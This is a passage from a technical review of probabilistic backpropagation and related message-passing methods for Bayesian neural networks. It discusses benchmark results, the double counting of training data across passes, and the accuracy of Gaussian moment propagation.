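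Some targets are harder to handle. With more than two classes, a network usually has one output per class and turns the outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which leaves the integral for Z with no closed form. Ghosh and colleagues tried a lower bound on log Z and an estimate from random samples of the outputs. Sampling worked better, but it adds random noise to the forward pass, and avoiding that noise was part of PBP's appeal. For counts, such as the number of bicycles hired in an hour, they approximated Z with a negative binomial distribution, which needs no sampling.

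Hernández-Lobato and Adams argue that the fixed variances in EBP, the algorithm of Soudry and colleagues, make its updates to the means inefficient and leave it without usable estimates of uncertainty. Learning the variances takes more memory, because PBP stores two numbers for every weight, whereas EBP with real weights needs no more memory than ordinary backpropagation.

PBP also learns the scale of its prior. EBP keeps the prior variance fixed at a large value, so training can't correct it if it suits the data badly. PBP has no learning rate, momentum or weight penalty to tune, but the user still has to choose the network size and the number of passes through the data.

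PBP did give up EBP's binary weights, because its Gaussian beliefs apply only to real-valued ones.

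## How did probabilistic backpropagation compare with its rivals?

Hernández-Lobato and Adams tested PBP on ten public regression data sets, with targets such as house prices, concrete strength and the drag on a yacht's hull. They compared it with ordinary backpropagation and a form of VI that Alex Graves had published in 2011. Every network had one hidden layer of 50 neurons, or 100 on the two largest data sets, Protein and Year. Each method went through the training data 40 times, updating the network after every example.

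Each test used a random tenth of the data, held out from training. Each data set was split this way 20 times, except Protein (five times) and Year (once). The errors below are root mean square errors (RMSE), in the units of each data set's target.

| Data set (examples) | Error, backpropagation | Error, PBP | Seconds, backpropagation | Seconds, PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing (506) | 3.228 | 3.014 | 677 | 13 |
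| Concrete (1,030) | 5.977 | 5.667 | 758 | 24 |
| Energy (768) | 1.098 | 1.804 | 675 | 19 |
| Kin8nm (8,192) | 0.091 | 0.098 | 2,001 | 156 |
| Naval (11,934) | 0.001 | 0.006 | 2,351 | 220 |
| Power plant (9,568) | 4.182 | 4.124 | 2,114 | 178 |
| Protein (45,730) | 4.539 | 4.732 | 4,831 | 485 |
| Wine (1,599) | 0.645 | 0.635 | 917 | 50 |
| Yacht (308) | 1.182 | 1.015 | 626 | 12 |
| Year (515,345) | 8.932 | 8.879 | 65,131 | 6,119 |

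PBP had the lowest error on six of the ten data sets, but its gains were much less certain than its losses. On Yacht, its error was 0.167 lower than backpropagation's, but the standard error of that difference was about 0.17. None of its gains on the repeated splits exceeded 1.3 standard errors, whereas its losses on Energy, Kin8nm, Naval and Protein were all at least four standard errors. These figures assume that the two methods' averages are independent. If both methods used the same splits, a paired test might show that some of the small gains are real.

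PBP did better against VI. Its error was lower on nine data sets, and its log-likelihood (the average log-probability of the unseen targets) was higher on eight, with near ties on Kin8nm and Naval. Hernández-Lobato and Adams blamed VI's poor results on its random sampling of weights, which adds noise to every update.

Adding layers helped PBP only up to a point. With two hidden layers, its error on Energy fell to 0.903 and on Yacht to 0.848. With four, these errors rose to 1.176 and 1.711. PBP did worse with four layers than with two on eight of the ten data sets, while backpropagation did worse on only two.

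### The speed advantage

In the table, backpropagation takes between 10 and 52 times as long as PBP, but backpropagation's times include a search over the learning rate, momentum and weight penalty. For each split, the researchers tried 30 settings, training each on 80 per cent of the training data, and then trained once more on all of it, which is as much training as 25 full runs.

On Year, a run of backpropagation took an estimated 2,600 seconds, compared with 6,119 for PBP. On Protein, it took about 190 seconds, compared with 485. A single run of PBP therefore took more than twice as long on both data sets. The estimates count the search's overhead as training time, so backpropagation may have been even faster. On the smallest data sets, the overhead is too large for such estimates to be useful.

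PBP's speed advantage thus came from having nothing to tune. On the Year dataset, searching over just two settings would have made backpropagation slower than PBP. But PBP is not a faster training algorithm for someone who already knows which settings work.

Updating after every example also handicapped backpropagation, which normally processes examples in batches. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, trained networks of the same size in batches of 32. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, removes neurons at random during prediction as well as training, and averages the resulting predictions. On the Naval dataset, training took 95 seconds, while PBP took 220 seconds to make a tenth as many passes through the data. Including the search for settings, Monte Carlo dropout took 276 seconds. The two groups may have used different hardware, so the times are only roughly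 comparable.

### Tests of the uncertainty estimates

Hernández-Lobato and Adams first compared PBP's predictions with those of HMC on an artificial problem. They drew 20 inputs between −4 and 4 and set each target to x³ plus noise with variance 9. The predictions of PBP and backpropagation both looked much closer to HMC's than VI's did, even though backpropagation has no distribution over its weights. They judged this from plots and gave no measure of the distance.

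The test of active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled next, was more demanding. The aim was to pick the input whose label was expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights the most. Because PBP assumes the same noise level for every input, this is the input with the largest predictive variance.

Each run started with 20 labelled examples and added nine more, either chosen this way or drawn at random. The researchers retrained a network with ten hidden neurons after each addition and repeated the procedure 40 times. They compared PBP with HMC, with the batch EP method of Jylänki and colleagues, and with a Laplace approximation that ignored correlations between weights. Each cell below gives the final error with random examples, then with chosen ones.

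| Data set | PBP | HMC | Batch EP | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 6.72 / 5.48 | 5.75 / 5.16 | 8.63 / 8.43 | 9.60 / 9.45 |
| Concrete | 12.42 / 11.89 | 10.56 / 11.48 | 16.77 / 16.90 | 16.89 / 16.94 |
| Energy | 3.74 / 3.40 | 3.25 / 3.12 | 3.62 / 3.63 | 10.11 / 10.14 |
| Kin8nm | 0.259 / 0.254 | 0.226 / 0.223 | 0.272 / 0.271 | 0.271 / 0.270 |
| Naval | 0.015 / 0.016 | 0.013 / 0.012 | 0.015 / 0.015 | 0.015 / 0.015 |
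| Power plant | 5.31 / 5.07 | 5.23 / 4.80 | 8.23 / 6.25 | 17.20 / 17.31 |
| Protein | 6.13 / 5.90 | 5.61 / 5.73 | 6.12 / 6.15 | 6.17 / 6.23 |
| Wine | 0.945 / 0.809 | 0.740 / 0.749 | 0.836 / 0.832 | 0.843 / 0.829 |
| Yacht | 5.39 / 4.06 | 4.64 / 3.21 | 15.17 / 15.44 | 15.93 / 15.46 |

Choosing the examples lowered PBP's error on eight of the nine data sets. HMC gained most clearly on Boston, Energy, Power plant and Yacht, and PBP also gained on all four. On Yacht, the error fell by 25 per cent for PBP and 31 per cent for HMC. These results are good evidence that PBP's variances are larger where the training data constrain its predictions less. They don't show that the variances are the right size, because halving the variance due to the weights at every input would lead to the same choices.

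HMC was more accurate than PBP on every data set under both conditions. On six data sets, HMC with random examples did better than PBP with chosen ones.

Batch EP and Laplace performed so poorly that they make weak comparisons. Their errors on Yacht and Concrete were close to the standard deviations of the targets, about 15 and 17, so both methods did about as badly as always predicting the average. Hernández-Lobato and Adams say Laplace failed because its simplified curvature matrix prevented it from finding suitable noise and prior precisions. They do not explain why batch EP failed, and it had performed much better in tests by Jylänki and colleagues, which used larger training sets.

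### Expectation backpropagation against probabilistic backpropagation

Ghosh and colleagues compared EBP and PBP directly, using versions they had extended to the same targets and neurons. On the ten regression data sets, with 100 passes and usually ten splits, PBP had an average error of 2.65 and an average log-likelihood of −1.34, compared with 3.87 and −2.11 for EBP. Because the errors are in different units, the average error depends mostly on the data sets with large errors, but PBP also did better on most of the individual data sets.

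With two hidden layers, PBP had a lower error than EBP on eight data sets and tied with it on Kin8nm. EBP did better only on Protein, where its error was 2.14 and PBP's was 4.25. No other method discussed here comes close to 2.14 on Protein, so the gap is more likely due to a difference in the data or their scaling than to an advantage of EBP.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested PBP and EBP on six of the text-classification tasks from the original EBP experiments. PBP averaged 7 per cent error and EBP 27 per cent. However, the real-weight EBP of Soudry and colleagues had averaged about 6 per cent on the same tasks, using threshold neurons and only three passes. The protocols differed, but the gap between the two EBP results suggests that the new version, with rectified linear units, was a poor substitute for the original, so the comparison does not show that PBP is the better classifier.

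One small experiment measured how far each method's predictive distribution was from the true one. The training set had ten points from two well-separated classes, and a self-tuning form of HMC provided the reference distribution. The average KL divergence was 0.783 for backpropagation, 0.084 for EBP and 0.074 for PBP. Nearly all of the improvement here came from averaging over uncertain weights, and learning their variances added little. EBP and PBP both still tended to underestimate the uncertainty.

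### Later results on the same data

The ten data sets became a standard benchmark, with PBP's published scores as a standard baseline. Gal and Ghahramani reported a higher log-likelihood than PBP's on all ten and a lower error on most. The exception was Yacht, where their error was 1.11 and PBP's was 1.02.

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained five networks from different random starting points and combined their predictions. These ensembles also had a higher log-likelihood than PBP on all ten data sets, but a higher error on five, including Energy (2.09 compared with 1.80) and Yacht (1.58 compared with 1.02).

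The noise model is a likely reason for this mixed result. PBP learns one noise level for the whole data set, while each network in the ensemble predicts a noise level for every input. *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wu, Nowozin and colleagues, 2018) tested both kinds of noise with the same VI method. The table compares log-likelihoods, where higher is better.

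| Data set | PBP | PBP's errors with one fixed variance | Dropout | Ensemble | Wu and colleagues, constant noise | Wu and colleagues, varying noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.57 | −2.52 | −2.46 | −2.41 | −2.58 | −2.41 |
| Concrete | −3.16 | −3.15 | −3.04 | −3.06 | −3.23 | −3.06 |
| Energy | −2.04 | −2.01 | −1.99 | −1.38 | −2.09 | −1.01 |
| Kin8nm | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
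| Naval | 3.73 | 3.6 to 3.8 | 3.80 | 5.63 | 5.84 | 6.29 |
| Power plant | −2.84 | −2.84 | −2.80 | −2.79 | −2.82 | −2.80 |
| Protein | −2.97 | −2.97 | −2.89 | −2.83 | −2.94 | −2.85 |
| Wine | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.93 | −0.94 | −0.96 | −0.90 |
| Yacht | −1.63 | −1.43 | −1.55 | −1.18 | −1.41 | −0.47 |
| Year | −3.60 | −3.60 | −3.59 | −3.35 | – | – |

With constant noise, the scores of Wu and colleagues are close to PBP's on most data sets, but not on Naval. Letting the noise vary raised the score on Energy from −2.09 to −1.01 and on Yacht from −1.41 to −0.47. Much of the ensembles' advantage over PBP may therefore come from modelling the noise better rather than from handling the weights better.

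The column with one fixed variance is a simple check on what these scores measure. Suppose PBP's predictions kept their actual errors, but every prediction had the same variance, equal to the mean squared error on the test data. The log-likelihood would then be

−½ log(2π × RMSE²) − ½

PBP never clearly exceeds this value, and on six data sets it is within 0.01 of it. PBP's variances differ from input to input, but this gave it no measurable advantage. The comparison slightly favors the fixed variance, which uses the test errors, but PBP's scores on this benchmark still mostly reflect its errors and are weak evidence of whether its uncertainty about the weights is right.

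Differences in training length also distort comparisons. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, pointed out that several papers had trained their own methods to convergence but compared them with published results from much shorter runs. When they retrained dropout for 4,000 passes and tuned its settings, dropout's error fell from 1.66 to 0.54 on Energy and from 1.11 to 0.67 on Yacht. They concluded that dropout now outperformed three of the four newer methods they examined, the exception being a version of PBP with correlated weights.

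PBP's scores come from only 40 passes, and later authors often copied them without rerunning the algorithm. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues copied them, as did *AutoDEUQ* (2021) and *Reliable Neural Networks for Regression Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). Their tables show that newer methods beat the 2015 results, but not how PBP would perform under the same conditions.

Researchers still use the benchmark, but comparisons have begun to omit PBP. In *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026) compared eight other methods on eight of the data sets, leaving out Protein and Year. Their networks had two hidden layers of 50 neurons and predicted a noise level for each input.

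An ensemble of five networks had the best average rank for log-likelihood, at 2.63. Two variational inference methods that need no sampling tied at 2.75, which is equivalent to a difference of one place in the ranking on one data set.

Since 2015, log-likelihoods have improved much more on some datasets than on others. The best result on Energy has risen from PBP's −2.04 to −0.38, and on Yacht from −1.63 to 0.04. On Boston it has risen only from −2.57 to −2.47, and on Wine from −0.97 to −0.93. Larger networks and varying noise account for some of the improvement, so these figures do not isolate the effect of better inference.

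### What the scores can establish

Small regression tasks can show that a method trains reliably, predicts about as well as its rivals and needs little tuning. They are also small enough for comparisons with HMC. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) criticises the field for relying heavily on these data sets, because the strengths of neural networks matter little on them. It also warns against abandoning them, since regression can expose faults that image classification does not.

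Random splits are a particular weakness because the test inputs resemble the training inputs, while a method's uncertainty matters most on unfamiliar inputs. The method in *Reliable Neural Networks for Regression Uncertainty Estimation* did not beat deep ensembles on random splits, but did when the test set consisted of outliers.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) showed directly in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* that a better log-likelihood can come from a worse approximation. They compared ten methods, including PBP, with a long run of HMC on artificial problems. All the regression methods used the same network, prior and known noise level, so PBP did not learn the prior and noise precisions as it normally would.

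In one problem, the training inputs had a gap between −1 and 1. HMC's 95 per cent intervals widened there, as they should, and had an average width of 3.09, compared with 2.01 for PBP's. The noise alone, with a standard deviation of 0.5, would give a width of 1.96, so PBP had almost no uncertainty left about the weights. Yet its log-likelihood was −0.25, better than HMC's −0.42, because its mean happened to be accurate in the gap. PBP's typical error was only 0.12, so the test targets seem to have had no noise added, which also favours narrow intervals.

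In another problem, only two of the 82 training inputs fell in the middle of the range, where the curve was harder to guess. PBP's intervals were again barely wider than the noise required, and this time its mean was wrong:

| | PBP | HMC |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 2.92 | 0.85 |
| Log-likelihood | −106.78 | −1.40 |
| Share of targets inside the 95 per cent intervals | 32% | 86% |
| Average width of those intervals | 0.81 | 1.79 |

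Yao and colleagues ran each method until it converged. PBP had the highest error, the lowest log-likelihood and the lowest coverage of all the methods tested. Repeated passes make PBP's variances too small, so part of this overconfidence may come from the length of training.

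## Can training data be reused without being counted twice?

A neural network rarely learns enough from one pass through its training data. Hernández-Lobato and Adams ran PBP for 40 passes, and Cheng and colleagues ran EBP for 120. ADF keeps no record of which examples it has processed, so each further pass double-counts the data by multiplying the same likelihoods into the belief again.

In the classifier with one weight, the prior was N(0, 1), and one example with input 1 and label +1 gave the exact posterior mean of 0.564 and variance of 0.682. Processing the same example again changes the mean to 0.850 and the variance to 0.535, and after five passes they are 1.26 and 0.350. The estimated probability that the weight is negative falls from 25 per cent after one pass to 12 per cent after two and under 2 per cent after five, although there is still only one observation.

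EP removes the example's site, the factor that approximates its likelihood, before processing the example again. Here the belief has a precision of 1.467, of which 1 comes from the prior and 0.467 from the site. Dividing out the site leaves the prior, so the update again gives a mean of 0.564 and a variance of 0.682.

K passes of ADF act roughly as if the data set contained K copies of every example. In the linear model, where each ADF update is exact, suppose the prior precision, the noise variance and every input are 1. One pass over 100 examples then gives the correct posterior precision of 101. Forty passes give 4,001, which makes the standard deviation too small by a factor of 6.3, or about √40. The factor will differ in a network, where the updates are approximate. Because the variance also sets ADF's step size, double counting slows later learning too.

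Hernández-Lobato and Adams acknowledged this risk in PBP, but argued that the method is meant for large data sets, on which fewer than 100 passes are feasible. However, the overcounting depends on the number of passes, not the size of the data set. Forty passes count the evidence 40 times, whether on Yacht's 308 examples or Year's 515,345. A large data set helps mainly because it leaves less uncertainty about the weights, so there is less to understate. Their argument is therefore weakest for small data sets, which made up most of their benchmark.

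EP's remedy takes a lot of memory because it stores a separate site for each training example. With 60,000 examples, a million weights and two 4-byte numbers per weight in each site, the sites take up 480 GB, compared with 8 MB for the belief itself.

### One average site for all the data

Li, Hernández-Lobato and Turner (2015), in *Stochastic Expectation Propagation*, replaced the separate sites with N copies of one average site f, where N is the number of examples:

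q(w) ∝ p(w) × f(w)^N

Stochastic EP then processes an example as ADF does, except that it first divides the belief by one copy of f. For a Gaussian, this subtracts (τ − τ₀)/N from the precision τ, where τ₀ is the prior's precision. The same rule applies to ν, the precision times the mean. The update moves f one Nth of the way towards the site that this example would get from the same cavity. The algorithm doesn't need to store f, because it can compute f from the belief and the prior.

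The table shows the standard deviation of the belief in the linear model with 100 examples.

| Passes | Exact posterior and EP | ADF | Stochastic EP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0995 | 0.0995 | 0.1246 |
| 5 | 0.0995 | 0.0447 | 0.0998 |
| 40 | 0.0995 | 0.0158 | 0.0995 |

Stochastic EP is underconfident at first, because after one pass f includes only about 63 per cent of the evidence. Its confidence then settles at the correct value. The mean keeps fluctuating slightly because recent examples count for more. If the examples always come in the same order, the last one has about 2.7 times the influence of the first. Li and colleagues suggest shrinking the steps over time, which removes this effect.

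In the linear model, using an average site has no other drawback, because an example's site does not depend on the cavity. In other models it does, and the average may poorly approximate an unusual example's contribution. With suitably decreasing steps, stochastic EP has the same fixed points as averaged EP. In *Expectation Propagation in the large-data limit* (2015), Guillaume Dehaene and Simon Barthelmé showed that these fixed points approach EP's own as the data grow, but only under restrictive conditions, including log-concave likelihoods. Networks with hidden layers generally do not have log-concave likelihoods.

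Li and colleagues first tested stochastic EP on linear classifiers. On six small data sets, ADF's error rates were mostly close to EP's, but its log-likelihoods were lower on all six. The gap was widest on a data set about crabs, where the log-likelihood was −0.242 for ADF, −0.125 for stochastic EP and −0.110 for EP. This is consistent with double counting, which should damage the variance more than the mean.

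A single average site worked less well on varied data. The researchers took 1,000 images of each handwritten digit and trained a classifier to tell odd digits from even ones. A 5 and a 9 are both odd but affect the weights very differently. With a single site, stochastic EP was only slightly better than ADF, although it was still improving when training ended. With a separate site for each digit, it came close to full EP while storing 10 sites instead of 10,000. In tests on artificial data, using more sites than the data had clusters brought no benefit.

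### Probabilistic backpropagation without double counting

Li and colleagues also ran PBP with ADF, EP and stochastic EP under the original experimental protocol. The original PBP uses ADF for the training examples, and the other two versions replace it with EP or stochastic EP.

| Data set | Error, ADF | Error, stochastic EP | Error, EP | Log-likelihood, ADF | Log-likelihood, stochastic EP | Log-likelihood, EP |
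|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kin8nm | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.896 | 1.013 | 1.005 |
| Naval | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 3.731 | 4.590 | 4.207 |
| Power plant | 4.124 | 4.165 | 4.191 | −2.837 | −2.846 | −2.852 |
| Protein | 4.727 | 4.670 | 4.748 | −2.973 | −2.961 | −2.979 |
| Wine | 0.635 | 0.650 | 0.637 | −0.968 | −0.976 | −0.958 |
| Year | 8.879 | 8.922 | 8.914 | −3.603 | −3.924 | −3.929 |

Stochastic EP did at least as well as EP overall, and it used about 65 GB less memory on the Year data set. But EP had a higher log-likelihood than ADF on only three of the six data sets, so removing the double counting did not reliably improve PBP's predictions.

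Li and colleagues give two reasons for ADF's good results. The number of passes was close to the best for ADF, and further passes generally made its results worse. They also suspect that PBP's approximations inside the network become more accurate as the belief includes more factors. This is plausible, because a narrower belief about the weights leaves less spread for the rectifiers to distort.

These scores are also a blunt test of double counting, because PBP's log-likelihoods on this benchmark mostly reflect the size of its errors.

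### Forgetting old evidence

Another way to limit double counting is to make the belief forget. Lucibello, Pittorino and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning via message passing algorithms based on belief propagation*, trained networks on mini-batches, small groups of examples that the algorithm processes together. The approximate posterior after one mini-batch, raised to a power ρ, becomes the prior for the next:

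next prior ∝ (posterior after this mini-batch)^ρ

With ρ = 1, one example per mini-batch and a single pass, this is ADF. With ρ = 1 and many passes, the belief concentrates on a single setting of the weights. Lucibello and colleagues wanted this because they were mainly looking for one good network, and in most layers they set ρ slightly above 1 to speed it up.

The collapsed networks predicted about as well as ones trained by gradient descent. On MNIST, networks with binary weights and neurons and two hidden layers of 501 neurons had an error rate of 2.6 per cent when trained by belief propagation and 2.2 per cent when trained by the gradient-based method. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the rates were 11.8 and 12.0 per cent.

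For Bayesian predictions, the researchers needed some uncertainty to remain, so they set ρ to 0.9999 in all but the last layer. Averaging over the belief then gave a lower error than using a single network. But this setting still allows a good deal of double counting. Raising a Gaussian to the power ρ multiplies its precision by ρ, so if every mini-batch adds a precision b, the total levels off at

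ρb/(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9999, the belief can accumulate the evidence of 9,999 mini-batches. One pass through MNIST takes 469 mini-batches of 128 images, so the belief can include each image about 21 times. Including each image about once would require a ρ of roughly 0.998, and recent mini-batches would still have more influence than older ones.

### One stored message per mini-batch

Sommerfeld, Helms and Herbrich (2025), in *Approximate Message Passing for Bayesian Neural Networks*, built on this work but kept a record of what each mini-batch had contributed. They call such a contribution a message. It is a Gaussian factor for each weight, like a site, but it covers a whole mini-batch. Training on a mini-batch takes four steps:

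1. Divide the belief by the mini-batch's stored message. On the first visit the message is flat, so nothing changes.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass for each example in turn, giving each example a temporary message of its own.
3. Repeat step 2 if necessary, replacing the temporary messages each time. The number of repeats increases as training goes on.
4. Multiply the temporary messages together, store the product and discard the individual messages.

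Each example therefore contributes to the final belief only once. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which make 391 mini-batches of 128. For a network with 890,000 parameters and two 8-byte numbers per parameter, storing one message per mini-batch takes about 5.6 GB, while storing a separate site for each image would take 712 GB. The temporary messages for the current mini-batch add nearly 2 GB.

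Sommerfeld and colleagues trained a convolutional network of about this size on CIFAR-10 for 25 passes and compared it with the same network trained by AdamW, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and by IVON, a recent VI method. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 78.3% | −1.736 | 0.046 |
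| IVON | 77.2% | −1.316 | 0.035 |
| Message passing | 77.3% | −0.997 | 0.029 |

Message passing was one percentage point less accurate than AdamW on CIFAR-10 but had the best log-likelihood and calibration. CIFAR-10 is a far harder task than any in the original PBP experiments. All three results are modest for this dataset, partly because the network had no residual connections or normalisation layers, two standard components that the message-passing software did not yet support. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from avoiding double counting, since neither rival is the same method with double counting left in.

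A smaller test suggests that some overconfidence remained. The researchers trained 100 networks on a noisy wave-shaped curve and checked how often their intervals contained the true curve outside the training range. Intervals of one standard deviation should contain it 68 per cent of the time, but did so 61 per cent of the time to the left of the training data and only 36 per cent to the right. Intervals of two standard deviations should contain it about 95 per cent of the time, but the rates were 86 per cent to the left and 68 per cent to the right. Counting each example once removes one cause of overconfidence, but the belief still ignores correlations between weights and the messages are approximate.

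The method also ran on a fully connected network with 5.6 million parameters. Training takes up to 100 times as long as with AdamW and uses more memory. Sommerfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the best VI methods still perform better on larger problems. To save memory, they suggest processing single examples and starting afresh on each pass, but note that this might reintroduce double counting.

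### Approximating the messages directly

Storing messages prevents data from being counted twice, but each message still has to pass through the network's multiplications and nonlinear functions. EP computes each message by dividing a projected belief by the old one. This division can produce negative precisions and makes each message depend on the others, so EP has to keep revising them.

*Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues, 2026) leaves out this step and computes each message only from the other quantities in the operation. Suppose a weight w multiplies a signal a to give z. The message to z has the mean and variance of the product wa, as in PBP's forward pass. The message to w uses the ratio z/a. A ratio of two Gaussians has no finite mean, because a can be arbitrarily close to zero, so DMA treats the sizes of z and a as log-normal, meaning their logarithms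 are Gaussian. The mean and variance of the ratio then have a closed form.

One forward and one backward pass per example are then enough, and every message has a positive precision, so removing one always leaves a valid Gaussian. DMA still makes several passes through the data, and it avoids double counting by replacing the stored message for each mini-batch.

The drawback of this stability is that no example can make DMA less certain about a weight, because multiplying by a message with positive precision always narrows the belief. Under exact updating, a surprising example sometimes increases uncertainty, as in the clutter problem. DMA in effect bans negative precisions, and a similar ban made EP inaccurate in Minka's tests.

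Herbrich and colleagues contrast DMA with PBP, which they say computes a cavity for every example. The PBP paper describes computing cavities only for the factors of the prior, not for the training data.

### What the error bound covers

The main theorem of Herbrich and colleagues limits the damage that one approximate message can do. Let δ be the KL divergence from the exact message to the approximate one. The belief is the product of this message and another one, which summarises everything else known about the same quantity. If h is the peak density of that other message and c is the integral of its product with the exact message, then

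KL(exact belief ‖ approximate belief) ≤ (h/c) δ

The bound is useful when the two messages agree. If both are N(0, 1), h/c is about 1.4. If one is N(4, 1) instead, c is much smaller and h/c is about 77, so the bound is weak for an example that strongly contradicts the current belief.

The theorem does not cover messages that pass backwards through a multiplication, because the exact message is not a proper distribution. For these, the researchers prove a separate bound that shrinks as 1/r², where r is the smaller of two ratios of absolute mean to standard deviation, one for z and one for the quantity that DMA divides by. The bound requires r to be at least 2. When the message goes to the signal, DMA divides by the weight, and only about a quarter of the weights have a ratio of at least 2 under the starting distribution in their main experiment.

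Both results concern a single message. In a network, many messages pass around loops, and Herbrich and colleagues say the most pressing open problem is to bound the error that accumulates over repeated sweeps.

### Tests of direct message approximation

The main experiment used a network with 83 weights and 200 noisy observations of a function of one variable. The researchers drew the true function from the network's own prior, so the model was correct by design. They repeated the test with 20 functions and measured predictions just outside the training range.

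DMA's median log-likelihood there was −0.80, compared with −4.05 for the best version of AdamW. AdamW gives a single network with a fixed noise level, so its intervals cannot widen away from the data, which greatly lowers its score on this test. A Laplace approximation that ignored correlations between weights is a fairer comparison. It did about as well as DMA in a separate run, scoring −0.77 to DMA's −0.82. IVON failed to converge on 14 of the 20 functions, but the researchers had chosen its settings on a single data set and ran it without mini-batches.

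When a wider network generated the data, the model could not match the true function exactly. In this case, AdamW with a well-chosen weight penalty scored 0.36 and DMA scored −0.01. DMA had no comparable setting to tune, and its results varied less from one function to the next.

The researchers did not compare DMA with EP, because EP would have needed damping or similar fixes and the result would have depended on which ones they chose. It is therefore unknown how much DMA gains by leaving out the division.

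Their largest network had 1,932 weights, four outputs and 1,500 training examples. DMA stopped after three passes and 0.72 seconds, while Adam, a close relative of AdamW, took 1.7 seconds for 100 passes. But DMA's fit was incomplete. Its log-likelihood on the training data was 0.73 per output, well below the true function's 1.38. The largest network that Sommerfeld and colleagues trained with the earlier messages was also nearly 3,000 times as large as this one.

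## How accurate is it to treat a network's activations as independent Gaussians?

EBP and PBP treat every pre-activation as Gaussian, ignore correlations between neurons in the same layer, and use a factorised distribution over the weights. These approximations introduce errors even when each example is counted only once.

How much each approximation matters depends on the network's depth. In a network with one hidden layer, that layer's inputs are fixed numbers, so independent Gaussian weights make its pre-activations independent and exactly Gaussian. PBP's formulas then give the exact mean and variance of the output under its approximate posterior over the weights, and only the output's Gaussian shape is approximate. PBP's main benchmark results come from networks of this kind. If their variances are the wrong size, the error comes from the approximate posterior, not the forward pass.

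### When is a weighted sum Gaussian?

In deeper layers, the pre-activations are no longer exactly Gaussian. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) makes the same point about networks with fixed weights and Gaussian inputs, where the pre-activations are exactly Gaussian only in the first hidden layer.

The output of a rectified linear unit is far from Gaussian because it has a spike at zero. If the pre-activation is N(0, 1), the Gaussian that matches the output's mean and variance puts about 25 per cent of its probability below zero, although the output is never negative. This mismatch can distort the shape of the distribution of the next layer's weighted sum, but not its mean and variance, which depend only on the means, variances and covariances of the sum's terms.

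By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian if no small group of terms dominates it. Skewness, a measure of asymmetry that is zero for a Gaussian, indicates roughly how many terms are enough. A rectified N(0, 1) has a skewness of 1.64, and a sum of K independent outputs of this kind with equal fixed weights has a skewness of 1.64/√K, which is 0.73 for five neurons and 0.23 for fifty. The skewness is much larger for neurons that are rarely active. If each pre-activation is N(−2, 1), one output has a skewness of about 12.3, and a sum of fifty still has 1.7.

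*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives an extreme example with one neuron per layer. The hidden neuron outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and moment matching replaces this distribution with N(1, 1). The next neuron switches on only if its input exceeds 3, which never happens but has a probability of 2.3 per cent under the Gaussian. Increasing the output weight can make the resulting error arbitrarily large.

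The Gaussian approximation is much more accurate in wider networks. Wu and colleagues' method, deterministic variational inference, fits a factorised Gaussian but replaces the usual random sampling with moment propagation. They trained networks with five layers of 125, 25 or 5 neurons and compared the propagated Gaussians with samples from the same weight distribution. In plots, the match looked good with 125 and 25 neurons and poor with 5.

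Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, compared computed and sampled variances in random networks with fixed weights, noisy inputs and 100 neurons per layer. The sampled variance was on average 1.0 per cent higher than the computed variance with four layers and 1.6 per cent higher with eight. Their method kept the correlations between neurons, so the results support the Gaussian assumption but not the independence assumption.

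### Errors in the tails

Thompson and colleagues tested the shape of the output distribution more closely. Their networks had an ordinary hidden layer, then a Bayesian hidden layer of the same width, then fixed output weights. They trained 20 networks at each of several widths from 8 to 256 neurons on the Energy data set, and compared moment propagation with drawing many samples from the same trained network. Moment propagation gave the right means, but its tails were too light, especially in narrow networks.

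They measured the gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give the same event. With 128 neurons, the distance averaged 0.017 over the test inputs and reached 0.064 at the worst one. So even in a fairly wide layer, the probability of some event could be wrong by 6.4 percentage points.

The Gaussian approximation tended to be worst for inputs far from the training data. In another test, Thompson and colleagues fitted a sine curve to 30 points with none between −1 and 1. Moment propagation agreed with sampling where there were data, but its 99 per cent intervals were too narrow in the gap. A Gaussian can have the right variance and still give intervals that are too narrow if the true distribution has heavier tails.

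An error of this size is tolerable for most regression problems, but it matters far more when estimating the probability of a rare event. Thompson and colleagues also modelled French motor insurance claims with a Bayesian layer of 16 neurons. Their network predicts the logarithm of the expected claim, so small errors in the output's upper tail become very large errors in euros. For drivers with a bad record, deterministic VI underestimated the probability of a claim above 80,000 euros by a factor of about 10⁸. Averaging over 1,000 random samples was just as bad, and sampling needed about 10¹¹ draws to reach the right answer. These are probabilities under the trained model, so the factor measures the error in propagation, not the model's error about real claims.

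Their alternative avoids the Gaussian assumption by propagating characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a random quantity X is

C(t) = E[e^{itX}]

It determines the whole distribution of X, and for a sum of independent terms it is the product of the terms' characteristic functions. The calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply the characteristic functions of the weights, each scaled by its input, to get that of a hidden neuron's pre-activation a.
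2. Apply the rectifier. The new characteristic function is P(a ≤ 0) + ∫ e^{ita} p(a) da, with the integral running from zero to infinity. The constant P(a ≤ 0) is the spike at zero, which a matched Gaussian would smear out.
3. Multiply the results for all the hidden neurons, scaled by their output weights, and recover the density with an inverse Fourier transform.

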